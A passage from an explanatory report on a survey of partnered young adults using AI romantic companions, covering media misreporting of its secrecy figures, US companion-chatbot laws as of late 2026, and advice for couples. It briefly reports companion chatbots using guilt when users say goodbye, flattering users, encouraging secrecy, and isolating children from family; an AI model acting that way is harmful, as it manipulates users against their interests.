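Most of the errors concern secrecy, which in the report applies to only some of the regular users. But Willoughby and colleagues open their press release by saying that "a surprising number" of partnered young adults are "maintaining secret romantic interactions" with chatbots, and they give the 1 in 7 figure in the next paragraph. Each statement is defensible by itself, but many people who read them together will think that all of the 1 in 7 keep their interactions secret. The correct breakdown comes further down the press release. On the institute's web page, they open with the same sentence and never give the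 breakdown.

Deseret News wrote that 1 in 7 young adults in couples "have a secret and frequent romantic attachment on the side". Its next sentence contradicts this by saying that "most of them" keep at least some aspect of it secret, and the correct figures appear lower in the article. KSL wrote of people "in secret romances", and East Idaho News reprinted the story. Treating the whole 1 in 7 as secret implies that 15% of partnered respondents hide their companion completely, more than three times the survey's figure of about 4.5%.

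The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a database of harms from AI, with summaries written by software. Its entry on the survey, *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults*, also describes all of the 1 in 7 as secret users. The software classed the finding as an "incident", meaning that harm has happened, rather than a "hazard", meaning that harm is only possible, on the grounds that the study shows these harms "are occurring". A one-time survey cannot show that chatbots caused the harm, and Willoughby had told Deseret News that it was unclear whether the chatbots or the poor relationships came first. The OECD prints a disclaimer that entries do not represent its official views, but the finding will still be included in any count of the database's incidents.

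Other retellings changed different details. AfroTech turned the 46% drop in odds into users being "46% less likely" to call their relationship stable, and wrote that companion use "contributes to" poorer communication. The Institute for Family Studies lists coverage of the report on its website, some of it wrong. According to one headline there, young adults involved in AI romance hide their full use from partners 69% of the time. Another article excerpted there dates the report to 2025, perhaps confusing it with *Counterfeit Connections*. A third gets the 1 in 7 figure right and specifies that these are people "seriously dating, engaged, or married".

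| Where it appeared | Altered version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Deseret News | 1 in 7 have a secret AI attachment | 1 in 7 often chat with a companion, and about half of regular users are not fully open about it |
| OECD | The same, with harm already occurring | Heavy use goes with lower stability, and the cause is unknown |
| Headline listed by the Institute for Family Studies | Users hide their full use 69% of the time | 69% of frequent users who were hiding their use thought it important that their partner not learn its full extent |
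| AfroTech | Users are 46% less likely to call their relationship stable | Heavy users' odds of a highly stable relationship were 46% lower, and the probability was about a third lower |
| Article excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies | A 2025 report | Published on 19 May 2026 |

A careful reporter could put the finding in two sentences:

In an online survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who said they were dating, engaged or married, 15% said they often chatted with an AI romantic companion. The sample came from opt-in panels and may not represent young couples in general. Among regular users, 30% said their partner did not know, and another 25% said their partner knew only in part. The survey cannot show whether AI companions harm relationships.

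### What the authors and the Institute for Family Studies want

Willoughby and colleagues mainly recommend teaching young adults that an AI companion differs from a relationship and that developers design companions to encourage attachment and longer use. They think young men may need special attention. In their article for the Institute for Family Studies, Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano add that couples need help talking openly about companions and setting boundaries.

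The authors are vaguer about the law. They write that "lacking any policy intervention", companion platforms are probably here to stay, and that educators, policymakers and the public should discuss them carefully. This could be read as a hint that lawmakers should intervene, but the authors propose no bill, age limit or design rule.

The case for education assumes that users feel good about their companions largely because they don't understand how the products influence their emotions. Willoughby and colleagues think this is so, but their survey did not test it, and they report no question about what users knew. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and has an AI husband called Jack, says in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Kay can't speak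 for every user, and people may know that a chatbot is a program without noticing how it keeps them talking. Still, many of them would learn nothing new from a leaflet explaining that the companion isn't real.

The Institute for Family Studies campaigns for technology laws through Toscano's initiative, but its pages on the survey do not link the findings to any particular bill. The survey seems to support the campaign more loosely, as one of a series of findings about AI and family life. When the institute promoted *Counterfeit Connections*, the Wheatley Institute's 2025 report, it also cited its own finding that 1 in 4 young adults think AI partners could replace real-life romance. In an appeal for donations below the 2026 article, the Institute for Family Studies says it tackles falling marriage rates, absent parents and loneliness with "original research and strong advocacy".

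In the press release, Toscano repeats the report's argument that developers build companions to hold on to users. That argument could support a law for children or for adults. The survey's figures cover only adults, so they are not evidence of how many children use companions or what happens to those who do.

### Companion-chatbot law in December 2026

American law on AI companions comes almost entirely from the states. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with such laws at the start of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Ten add protections for minors, such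 as blocking sexual content or giving parents controls. New York was one of the two states without these protections until it passed a second law in October.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The law's text (California Legislature, *CA SB243*) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Companies must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users in danger to a crisis line, and publish details of how they do this.

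New York's first companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, has a stricter rule on notices. Under New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, even if nobody could mistake the companion for one. It must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the company must also detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service.

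Both states went much further for minors in 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law's requirements include risk assessments and independent audits. By default, a child's AI companion will send no notifications, have time limits and keep only limited memories of earlier conversations. Companies become liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family.

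Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that it bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18. A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions or that the two have an actual relationship, and it may not encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

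| State law | Status in December 2026 | For users of any age | For minors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; suicide and self-harm procedure | Reminders every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Age checks | Restrictive default settings; measures against romantic role-play and manipulation |
| New York, first law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide and self-harm procedure | – |
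| New York, second law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Age checks | Ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature |

Congress appears not to have passed a law on AI companions yet. The House approved a package on children's online safety on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reports that the package omits a "duty of care", a general obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

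The federal bills also concentrate on children. According to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the House's KIDS Act and the Senate's CHATBOT Act would require companies to tell all users that a chatbot isn't human, while the Youth AI Privacy Act would require this only for minors. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the senators' bill would forbid romantic interactions between chatbots and children. Senators John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California introduced another bill. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes its aims as children's safety, privacy and power for parents.

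More state laws are likely. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

### What the laws mean for an adult with a partner

A married man of 28 might chat every night with an AI girlfriend he created in ChatGPT, knowing that she is a program. In California he might never see a notice, because no reasonable person in his position would be misled. In New York he would see one every day, and another if he was still chatting three hours later. His wife would not see a notice in either state, since the notices are for the user.

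If a married man writes to a companion chatbot that he wants to kill himself, the company must refer him to a crisis service. That could matter far more to him and his wife than any notice. He may also be able to sue if the company violates the law, though not over the state of his marriage. SB 243 lets individuals seek damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

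Many Wheatley respondents used ChatGPT, and whether these laws cover it depends on how each one is worded. The law firm ZwillGen reads SB 243 as applying to any AI system capable of serving a user's social or emotional needs, while the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general chatbots. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

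A few other provisions would also affect him. Washington's law will bar chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several states forbid them to pose as mental health professionals, which could affect someone who takes his marital troubles to an AI "therapist". He may also have to show that he is an adult. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's second law requires companies to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which does not rely on government identification, and then delete the age data.

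The provisions closest to the concerns in the Wheatley report apply only to users under 18. New York's ban on encouraging secrecy would not stop an AI girlfriend from suggesting that a married man hide the relationship from his wife. California's rule that notifications be off by default would not have helped the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend. None of these laws restricts romantic role-play between a chatbot and a consenting adult, or requires anyone to tell a partner about it.

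General consumer law covers adults. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a case could lead to changes for users of all ages without a new law, though the allegations concern deception by a company, not infidelity.

### Whether adults need more rules

Supporters of further rules can point out that manipulation also works on adults, as De Freitas and his colleagues found when they tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes. Lawmakers have already judged similar tactics unacceptable for children. A wife who never agreed to the companion may also lose her spouse's time and attention because of a design that serves the company.

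Privacy is a serious objection to any rule aimed specifically at couples. To comply, a company would have to know which users had partners and which chats were romantic. A duty to inform the partner would be worse, since it would expose people's sexual fantasies and could endanger people with violent partners. Even ordinary age rules require adults to prove their age before having a private conversation.

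Adults are also entitled to choices that others consider foolish. Kay has decided that her AI husband is good for her, and a legislature would need a strong reason to overrule her. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic", age verification and blanket bans even for children, and recommends safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress making such decisions for parents. The case for leaving the decision to the user is stronger when the user is an adult.

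The Wheatley survey cannot answer these objections because it cannot show that restricting AI companions would help couples. Lawmakers who cited the "1 in 7" figure would also be using a number that other surveys suggest is too high.

A state could more easily defend a narrow design rule, such as one forbidding AI companions from using guilt or pleading when a user of any age tries to end a chat. The evidence would come from experiments rather than the survey of couples, and the company would not need to know the user's age or marital status. Regulators could check compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading its reply. Broader bans on flattery or emotional manipulation would be harder to apply. Gluck told the Associated Press that New York's law for minors already raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

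### What couples and counsellors can take from the survey

Opinion is so divided on what counts as cheating with AI that partners can't assume they agree. A therapist quoted by AARP advises couples to "outline everything up front", including what each of them uses AI for and whether an AI relationship counts as cheating.

The agreement should cover particular behaviour, because "using AI" is too broad. A woman might be happy for her boyfriend to ask ChatGPT how to apologise to her, but not for him to describe their sex life to it. Another couple might accept explicit role-play but not nightly declarations of love. Couples should also decide whether they may read each other's chats or only need to know that the chats exist. Willoughby and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone might create sexual images or a companion based on their real partner, which seems a clear case for asking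 that partner first.

Counsellors could add a neutral question about AI to those they already ask about pornography, friendships and social media. Using a companion is, on its own, poor evidence of a failing relationship. Most heavy users in the survey were not in "highly stable" relationships, but neither were most other respondents. A counsellor can infer even less from the result about a client who tried a companion twice out of curiosity.

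Hiding the use of a companion deserves more attention than the use itself. Another therapist quoted by AARP considers secrecy the biggest warning sign, especially deleting messages or lying about how intense the attachment is. Even when a client has been secretive, a counsellor should find out whether they are hiding an attachment or are merely embarrassed. It would also help to ask when the chats began, what the client gets from them and what was happening between the partners at the time, since the answers could show whether the couple's problems began before the chats did.
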